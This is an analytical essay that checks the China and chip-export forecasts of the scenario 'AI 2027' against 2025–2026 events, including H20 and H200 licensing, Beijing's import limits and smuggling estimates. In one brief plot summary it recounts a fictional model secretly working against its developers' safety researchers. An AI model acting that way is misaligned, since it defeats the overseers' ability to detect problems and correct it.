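# AI 2027's China and Chip-Export Predictions Compared with the Events of 2025 and 2026

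## What AI 2027 said about China and chips

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The story runs from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. AI systems start as unreliable office assistants, gradually take over the work of AI research, and by December 2027 are far better than the best people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings, one in which the leading company slows down and one in which it races on.

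Much of AI 2027's plot is about a contest between the United States and China, largely over chips. To avoid singling out real firms, AI 2027 invents an American leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. A large AI model needs many thousands of specialized processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since late 2022. In the story, how many chips reach China despite the restrictions and how Beijing responds to them determine how close DeepCent stays to OpenBrain, and therefore how much time the US government thinks it has for caution.

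### How the authors count computing power

In AI, "compute" means the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running AI models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's research supplement on chips, measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, the standard top-end chip of 2023 and 2024. The supplement converts other chips to H100e using total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure in US export rules. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16), and a chip with a TPP of 7,900 is half an H100e.

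Dean counts a chip as "AI-relevant" only if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area) of at least 4. These thresholds include chips that are at least roughly a quarter as efficient as an H100. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to stay under the US limits, has a TPP of only about 2,400. On a strict reading, it is not AI-relevant, but a footnote in *AI 2027* includes H20s in China's total.

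TPP also doesn't measure memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. China makes HBM only in small amounts. Dean considers TPP most relevant to training a model, but also a strong proxy for how well a chip runs one. It is a poor proxy for the H20, which has a modest TPP but a lot of memory.

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts this file for anyone to download. OpenBrain keeps its weights secret, which is why the story includes spies.

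### The claims and their dates

The authors' claims about China, from the text of *AI 2027* and its footnotes, run as follows:

- Mid-2025: China has 1.5 million H100e.
- Mid-2026: China has 3 million H100e, about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. It gets there by smuggling Taiwanese-made chips, buying older ones and producing its own, which are about three years behind the US-Taiwanese frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best.
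- Mid-2026: the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party starts to nationalize AI research. Almost 50% of China's compute works for a collective led by DeepCent. Over 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a giant datacenter at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.
- End of 2026: the CDZ's share of new chips passes 90%. The companies in the collective share model weights and divide tasks between their datacenters.
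- February 2027: the CDZ holds 2 million H100e, 40% of China's compute, and draws 2 gigawatts of power. Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model.
- August 2027: the CDZ holds 5 million H100e, 60% of China's compute, and draws 4 gigawatts. China's share of world compute is 10%, against 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies. DeepCent is two months behind. Washington tightens its chip controls.

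The numbers are reasonably consistent. If three million H100e is 12% of the world total in mid-2026, that total is 25 million. Dean projected 18 million for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026, and steady growth between the two gives about 27 million at midyear. The August 2027 figures imply about 8.3 million H100e in China and 83 million in the world, close to the 80 million in Dean's table for the last months of that year.

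The 12% is based on Dean's estimate of China's existing share, which Dean expected to stay roughly constant through December 2027. The exact figure varies within the supplement, from 14% for late 2024 to about 13% for 2027 and about 12% in the summary. These are shares of world compute used by Chinese organizations, wherever the machines are. Dean estimated that China's four largest internet companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned about 9% of the world total at the end of 2024. Dean then added half of another 9% belonging to owners outside the United States and China, reasoning that much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese firms probably rented it or smuggled it home. The footnote in *AI 2027*, however, puts 3 million H100e "in China". The number of machines in China could be quite different from the number available to Chinese firms, and *AI 2027* does not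 distinguish between them.

Keeping a constant share would also require China to more than double its stock every year, because Dean forecasts that the world's stock will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. AI 2027 has China's stock doubling between mid-2025 and mid-2026, through a mix of smuggled, Huawei-made and legally imported chips.

AI 2027 explains why pooling stops at 50% and 80%. The compute outside the collective is busy with work such as running social networks' recommendation algorithms, and much of it sits in small clusters scattered around the country. Some companies have already placed large chip orders for other purposes and do not want to hand everything over. At first the companies share only ideas while they finish their current work. In mid-2026 the CDZ has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to fill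 it. One or two American companies have larger clusters spread over several sites.

### How one claim leads to the next

AI 2027 predicted that China would keep its share of world compute because export controls would, in Dean's words, "stay poorly enforced". The controls would still prevent China from increasing that share, and the chips it did get would be older and harder to use. In the scenario, this limited compute is divided among rival companies with little government support, and DeepCent does impressive work but still ends up six months behind.

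In the scenario, a six-month lag is dangerous because OpenBrain uses its models to do AI research. By early 2026 the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without them, and the speedup grows with each new model. A company with weaker models gets a smaller speedup, so its lag could grow. Hawks in the Party make this case to the General Secretary, who has until then distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing. Pooling chips is the natural response for a government that cannot quickly obtain more but can decide who uses the ones it has.

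Pooling does not make up for China's weaker models, however, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. The theft succeeds in February 2027. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage because the Chinese have cut the CDZ off from outside networks. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, although it is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. New American chip controls make the gap more likely to grow. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, while Chinese diplomats approach Washington about an arms control treaty without success.

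The two-month gap shapes the plot. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and they propose to stop using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is two months behind and would take the lead. Without a close Chinese rival, the scenario would need another reason for OpenBrain to continue.

Some predictions in this chain can come true even if the earlier ones do not. AI 2027 could be right that Chinese laboratories trail by six months but wrong about why, since the gap may have little to do with how many chips they own. They might, for instance, learn a great deal from American models. The CDZ figures for 2027, however, depend entirely on Beijing's decision in mid-2026. Without that decision, there is no site to hold 2 million H100e in February 2027 and no protected place to keep stolen weights.

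AI 2027 placed OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, so DeepCent's six-month lag put it in the middle of that group. In their first review of the forecast, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found the top American companies only zero to two months apart. With gaps that small, a Chinese company six months behind the leader is also behind several other American companies.

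### What was already known in April 2025

When AI 2027 came out, the United States had been tightening its chip-export controls for two and a half years. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licenses for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. The rules covered Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so needed no license. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and adopted limits based on TPP and performance density, which covered the new chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration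 issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world from that May, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. In March 2025 BIS added dozens of Chinese organizations, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, to the list of buyers that need a license. On the day the scenario came out, Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a license.

Anyone following the subject therefore knew that the controls had gaps, that Nvidia designed products to fit them and that smugglers were at work. Describing those facts took no foresight. AI 2027 predicted that the gaps would stay about the same size.

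*AI 2027* also forecast that the gap in quality between Chinese and American models would stay near its existing size or grow slightly, putting it at "about six months" in mid-2026. Some people expected the gap to vanish after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, and it was competitive with OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model of this kind, which had come out in full a month earlier. *AI 2027* argues in a footnote that the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for a long time and would have had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1's release. That seems right, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1.

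AI 2027 predicted that China would pool its chips and laboratories, and gave a date, a place and several percentages. Nothing like this existed in April 2025. The prediction is the boldest of the scenario's China claims for 2026 and the most direct test of its picture of Chinese politics.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, had predicted in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came well over a year earlier, in late 2022, as Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the scenario.

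### Four verdicts, and the authors' own grading

Each claim can receive one of four verdicts:

- Held: the date has come, and the best available evidence puts the outcome at or near what the authors described.
- Partly held: some components of the claim came true and others did not, or the outcome went in the predicted direction and was clearly off in size.
- Failed: the date has passed and the evidence points the other way.
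- Not yet due: the authors date the event after early December 2026. This covers everything from February 2027 onward, including the theft, the CDZ's growth and the tighter controls of August 2027.

A claim that was already true in April 2025 can still count as having held, but it is little evidence of forecasting skill. When estimates span a wide range, as they do for China's compute, a figure inside that range has held only in a weak sense.

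The dates are less firm than the list suggests. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says China wakes up around the same time as the US government, in early 2027, but the scenario puts a passage titled "China Wakes Up" in mid-2026. Alexander also describes the whole scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, faster than most of the team expected. The mid-2026 date is the better one for judging the predictions because the detailed claims and numbers are attached to it.

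One possible defense of AI 2027 is that its predictions about China may be late rather than wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the roughly 15 months between AI 2027's publication and mid-2026 would stretch to 23, which would move "China Wakes Up" to around March 2027. This argument is somewhat convincing for events that follow from AI getting better, such as the Party's alarm. It is less convincing for a decision by one government, because there is no particular reason for the timing of that decision to follow benchmark scores.

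AI 2027 called its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", because 2026 was nearer and because the forecast for that period mostly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark performance. The prediction of China's share of compute fits that description, and the prediction of how far its models would lag comes fairly close. There was no trend from which to predict the General Secretary's change of heart, so that prediction rests on the kind of political guesswork that fills the 2027 chapters, even though it falls within the better-grounded period.

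Their first grading, of 12 February 2026, covers only the passages for mid-2025 and late 2025, not the main China passage. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assessed that passage in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August. They raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's and called the mid-2026 section "more of a miss". They thought that Beijing had not consolidated its AI projects or given heavy priority to acquiring compute, and concluded that "China Wakes Up" generally had not happened yet. They considered the six-month lag basically right, although copies of the post give different figures for the measured gap, about four months in one and about seven in another. They still found 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute, though they said they did not have a good sense of the real figure.

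The AI 2027 team's grading of its own predictions is useful for showing what the team concedes, but it is weaker evidence about China. The team members say they are not China experts, and they concluded that no consolidation had taken place because they would probably have heard about it. They declined to grade the forecast for DeepCent's compute because they had too little data on the largest Chinese company. They did not address the three-year lag in Chinese chips or the smuggling estimate, which are among the assumptions behind the 12% figure.

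## American decisions on selling the H20 and H200 to China

In AI 2027, American chip controls change little before August 2027, and about a million legal chips, such as Nvidia's H20, reach China between mid-2025 and mid-2026. An H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 H100s, so a million of them add roughly 150,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), a tenth of the 1.5 million H100e that China's stock grows by that year in the scenario.

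This assumption looked safe when AI 2027 came out. *Ball game’s over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, puts Nvidia's H20 sales to China in 2024 at hundreds of thousands of chips, worth $12 billion to $15 billion. No rule prevented Nvidia from selling as many again until the US government imposed one six days after AI 2027's release.

### What the American limits measure

The published rules of April 2025 sorted data-center chips by TPP and performance density. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more were controlled at any density. Chips between 2,400 and 4,800 were exempt only if their density was below 1.6, meaning they were very large for their speed. Chips between 1,600 and 2,400 were exempt if their density was below 3.2, and chips below 1,600 were not controlled. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small,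 efficient chips.

Because the export thresholds are fixed, a chip designer can work out exactly how much speed to remove. The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, both just within the limits. It is a cut-down version of the H200, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and keeps most of the H200's memory speed but little of its processing speed. In 2025 Nvidia also designed the B30A, a chip for China based on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

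| Chip | TPP | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | No license needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Approved in December 2025 |
| B30A | about 30,000 | about 1.9 | about 144 GB | about 4.0 TB/s | Never approved |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so one H200 counts as one H100e. The B30A never went on sale, and its figures are approximate. Its TPP is high partly because the measure uses whichever number format gives the highest result, and Blackwell chips can calculate with very short, 4-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, the B30A would be only about a quarter faster than the H200. McGuire points out in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which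 helps in running models. President Trump declined to allow the B30A and then approved the H200, so the refusal denied China less performance than the TPP figures suggest.

### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The notice imposed this requirement without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. The company first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, a figure that Brookings and many others repeat, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion.

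In July the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would grant licenses for the H20. Trump defended the decision in August by calling the chip obsolete. In return for the licenses, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China. The deal's legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute bars fees for licenses.

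Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Fortune (2025) reported that a few customers in China had licenses by late August, but the licenses were of little use because the Chinese government discouraged the purchases.

Brookings states that Nvidia sold no H20s after the July reversal, which is nearly correct, but Nvidia's own figures show a small number of sales. In its results for the quarter to 27 July, Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China and about $650 million in sales to a buyer elsewhere, which may have contributed to the differing accounts. Under the licenses that followed in August, the company took in about $60 million from H20 sales. Nvidia does not publish unit counts, but H20s sold for roughly $12,000 to $15,000 each, so $60 million would be 4,000 or 5,000 chips. By the same conversion,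 the $4.6 billion in H20 sales in early 2025 was more than 300,000 chips.

### Trump's approval of the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 was the most powerful chip any American administration had allowed China to buy since export controls began.

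BIS changed its rules to match on 13 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications for such chips. Now it would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B30A, with a TPP of about 30,000, would exceed the first. Unlike under the old thresholds, a chip below the new limits still needs a license, but it has a better chance of getting one.

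The rule also required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or use up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. Shipments of any chip model to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the buyer had to check who was using them and keep them from military users.

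The government collected its 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would not ordinarily pass through the United States. But according to Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, the license requires every H200 to be inspected in the United States before it ships to the customer, and entering the country makes the chip liable to a 25% tariff. This looks like a more careful version of the 15% arrangement for the H20, because the constitutional ban on taxing exports does not apply to a tariff on imports, even if the goods leave again soon afterward.

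Many members of Congress from both parties wanted to reduce or end this trade. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators took it out in December. The January rule kept part of the idea in its conditions on American supply. A few days before Trump's announcement, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have barred the Commerce Department from loosening the controls for 30 months. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales in much the way it can block arms sales. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. None of these bills stopped the Commerce Department from issuing the first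 H200 licenses in February.

### Why so few H200s crossed the border

Nvidia had licenses from February, but Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. In its report on the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia said that the licenses covered small amounts for specific customers, that it had earned nothing from them, and that it did not know whether China would allow any imports. It shipped no Hopper data-center chips to China that quarter.

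By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Trump met Xi that month and said afterward that China had not bought any "because they chose not to". On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's count included Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

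The two governments' conditions were hard to satisfy together. Each chip had to go through an inspection in the United States, which probably did not reassure Chinese regulators, judging by the security objections they had already raised to the H20. The American license named a customer, but each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of these chips off the mainland and directed them toward Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips.

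Chinese officials also wanted to control how the chips were used. According to a July report in the technology publication *The Information*, they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Officials preferred Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. The US administration hoped that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, and Beijing restricted purchases largely to avoid that dependence, so different paperwork would not have settled the disagreement.

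### The first deliveries and Nvidia's withdrawal

The import block loosened a little over the summer. Tom's Hardware reported on 19 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. The change seems to have surprised Nvidia. In its August forecast for the quarter to 25 October, the company assumed no revenue from data-center processors in China, but it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there.

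The number of chips that the $2.4 billion paid for is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story of 6 November, reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by late October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to roughly $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. If Nvidia charged between $25,000 and $35,000 per chip, the total would be roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips.

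The same story says that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that some more had arrived by indirect routes. Unless there were more buyers than "several" suggests, these add up to fewer chips than Nvidia's revenue implies, so some of the chips it had sold were probably still outside the mainland.

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported a far larger stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At $25,000 or more each, those chips would be worth at least $15 billion, many times what Nvidia had earned from the licenses, so either most of them still belonged to Nvidia or its suppliers, or the estimate is too high. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that Nvidia still held about 500,000 chips built largely for Chinese customers, which is broadly consistent with the Reuters report.

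On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company's Chinese sales came under closer scrutiny as a result. On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The day before the call, the US government issued new rules aimed at chips in Chinese companies' overseas data centers.

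Nvidia may have stopped the sales to distance itself from a trade that had become politically dangerous at home, or because it had given up on a market whose government would not let the goods in. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, the new chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", which is consistent with either explanation. In either case, Nvidia had little revenue to lose. It had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter in which China brought in $2.4 billion, so the licensed sales were worth only about 2% of its business.

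### The argument over selling

Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to keep building on American chips. A company that has written software for Nvidia's processors has to rework it to use Huawei's, and the more software it has, the more expensive the switch. Brookings describes the idea behind the H200 decision as making Chinese companies dependent on chips a step below the best, so that they would not bother to develop good ones and would always stay behind. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States.

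McGuire answers that Huawei cannot take over the market Nvidia would leave. Even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire estimates that it would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese demand is much larger than Chinese supply, companies will buy every Huawei chip they can get whether or not Nvidia is also selling, so American sales add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. This argument holds as long as the shortage lasts, even if Huawei's actual production differs from McGuire's estimates.

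A second difficulty, which Brookings describes, became clear only after the policy took effect. Dependence on a supplier is a weakness if the supplier may cut off sales, and the United States had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025. Chinese officials could reasonably expect the same to happen with the H200 once their companies relied on it. They were also willing to accept worse products for a time. Brookings compares the chip policy with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. China kept both out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese network, UnionPay, grew into a serious competitor.

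Chinese companies do depend on Nvidia, and still want its chips and software. But the Chinese government is also aware of this dependence and can overrule the companies.

Opponents of the sales argue that China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. DeepSeek has said repeatedly that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia shipped three million H200s to China in 2026, about 9% of all the computing power it would make that year, China would gain more than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally and each put its share in a single data center, each center would be almost three times as large as the biggest then in operation. Three million H200s are also equivalent to three million H100e, the amount AI 2027 predicted for all of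 China in mid-2026.

Brookings replies that Chinese companies have little need for American chips. They can design models for domestic processors, as DeepSeek did with V4, and for most business purposes being a few months behind the best American model makes little difference. Demand in late 2026 is hard to reconcile with this argument. The price of an H200 server tripled in a year, and Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

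A better reply is that the danger McGuire described depended on Beijing letting the chips in, which it mostly did not do. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That was a fair reading in December 2025, when the tactic seemed to have worked. But after the United States offered the H200, which is more than six times as fast, China kept nearly all H200s out for another seven months. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but a settled wish to limit reliance on American suppliers explains its behavior at least as well.

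Brookings went too far in the other direction when it said in June 2026 that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. H200s began to arrive within about two months. Beijing tightly rationed American chips but did not ban them. So far, the sales have produced little of the dependence their supporters hoped for, and the H200s that have arrived are a small fraction of the three million in McGuire's calculation.

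### Policy and quantity in the scenario

AI 2027 wrongly assumed that written American policy would stay much the same. The government stopped legal sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. That winter it also allowed sales of the far more powerful H200, and in November 2026 it acted against Chinese companies' data centers abroad. But it never licensed Blackwell chips for sale in China, which is consistent with the scenario's description of a country relying on older hardware. The tightening that AI 2027 predicts for August 2027 is not yet due.

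AI 2027 also described enforcement as poor. Most of the evidence on that concerns smuggling, but the administration was reluctant to add restrictions while negotiating with Beijing. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had put no Chinese company on its export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions.

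AI 2027's forecast of a million legal chips in the year to mid-2026 was far too high. Nvidia sold perhaps 5,000 H20s in China and, in Kessler's words, a "very small quantity" of H200s. AMD's licensed sales, worth a few hundred million dollars in late 2025, might bring the total to tens of thousands of chips. The three million RTX Pro cards would exceed the forecast if they arrived, but the reports describe orders rather than deliveries, and they came months after that period.

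Counting chips makes the forecast look somewhat worse than it was, because an H200 has almost seven times the computing power of an H20. The 70,000 to 95,000 H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold between late July and late October 2026 come to about half of the 150,000 H100e that a million H20s would have supplied. So Chinese customers did buy a good part of the predicted computing power, but a few months late and as H200s, which there was no reason to expect when AI 2027 was written.

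AI 2027 was more seriously wrong about which country was limiting the supply. In the scenario the United States does, but from August 2025 China set the tighter limit on legal chips. Washington was prepared to let in about a million H200s, if all ten approved companies had the full American allowance of 100,000 each. Beijing's reported ceiling was under 200,000. A government desperate for computing power would not have left 600,000 H100e in Hong Kong warehouses, a fifth of the stock that the scenario gave the entire country.

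Legal imports have little effect on the 12% figure. Without any, the scenario's China would still have had about 2.85 million H100e in mid-2026, or a little over 11% of the world total. Smuggled chips and Huawei's production supply nearly all of the growth the scenario requires.

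## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

*AI 2027* predicted that smugglers would bring China about 60,000 GB300s in the year to mid-2026. A GB300 is an Nvidia product that contains two B300s, the fastest Blackwell processors, and counts as 7.5 H100e in the scenario. The smuggled GB300s would therefore provide 450,000 H100e, or 30% of the computing power that China was predicted to add that year. *AI 2027* also assumed that the United States would continue to enforce its export controls poorly.

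Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centers outside China. This was generally legal until November 2026, so better enforcement would not have stopped it.

### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

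Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method starts with chips leaving legitimate sellers outside China. Epoch listed 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total.

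The estimated total depends heavily on that guess. With a hypothetical 150,000 H100e in known cases after the reductions, the total would be under 190,000 if those cases are 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they are 25%, and 1.5 million if they are 10%. Epoch AI's actual results for this method are similar, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000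 to 2.3 million.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the computing power on the list, and no court has ruled on either. The market method is weaker for 2025 because journalists published less that year about how many dealers there were.

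Combining the methods makes the range narrower than the evidence justifies. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which tends to cancel out their errors if the errors are independent. But the two sets of evidence probably include some of the same chips, and they draw on some of the same reporting. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are fairly close to Epoch AI's, but they provide little independent confirmation because ChinaTalk's estimate and much of Epoch AI's market method build on the think tank's work.

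### Comparing the estimate with the forecast

The 660,000 figure covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025, while the scenario's 450,000 covers a single year. Epoch AI's annual figures are a better comparison.

| Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, estimated | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025, estimated | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026, forecast | 120,000 (in 60,000 GB300s) | 450,000 | none given |

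Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is very close to AI 2027's forecast, but the two periods overlap by only six months. Some of the 2025 smuggling happened before the scenario's year began. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, while the American ban on the H20 was in force. Epoch AI does not know whether the black market recovered after the ban ended, and its estimate does not cover 2026.

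The units also differ, because AI 2027 counts a GB300 as 7.5 H100e based on its speed with 4-bit numbers, whereas Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit calculations. By Epoch AI's measure, a Blackwell processor equals about 2.5 H100e and a GB300 about 5, which lowers AI 2027's forecast to about 300,000 H100e. Smugglers therefore probably brought in more during 2025 than AI 2027 expected for the year its forecast covers.

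Both versions of the forecast fall well inside Epoch AI's range, but the range is so wide that this only weakly supports the prediction. AI 2027 also correctly predicted that smugglers would obtain Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell processors made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the server maker Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's auditors and tried to deceive Commerce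 Department inspectors. The defendants are presumed innocent. According to Fortune (2026), Supermicro said that the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought, though many accounts treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's servers went there, but they don't give a total. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, $510 million is roughly 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the servers were diverted.

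Within two weeks, prosecutors announced another case, accusing two Americans and a Hong Kong national of planning to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the accused failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. An indictment therefore doesn't always show that chips reached China. Completed cases can provide much firmer evidence but tend to involve fewer chips. In the Hao Global case, for example, a plea deal supports Epoch AI's count of 1,776 H100s.

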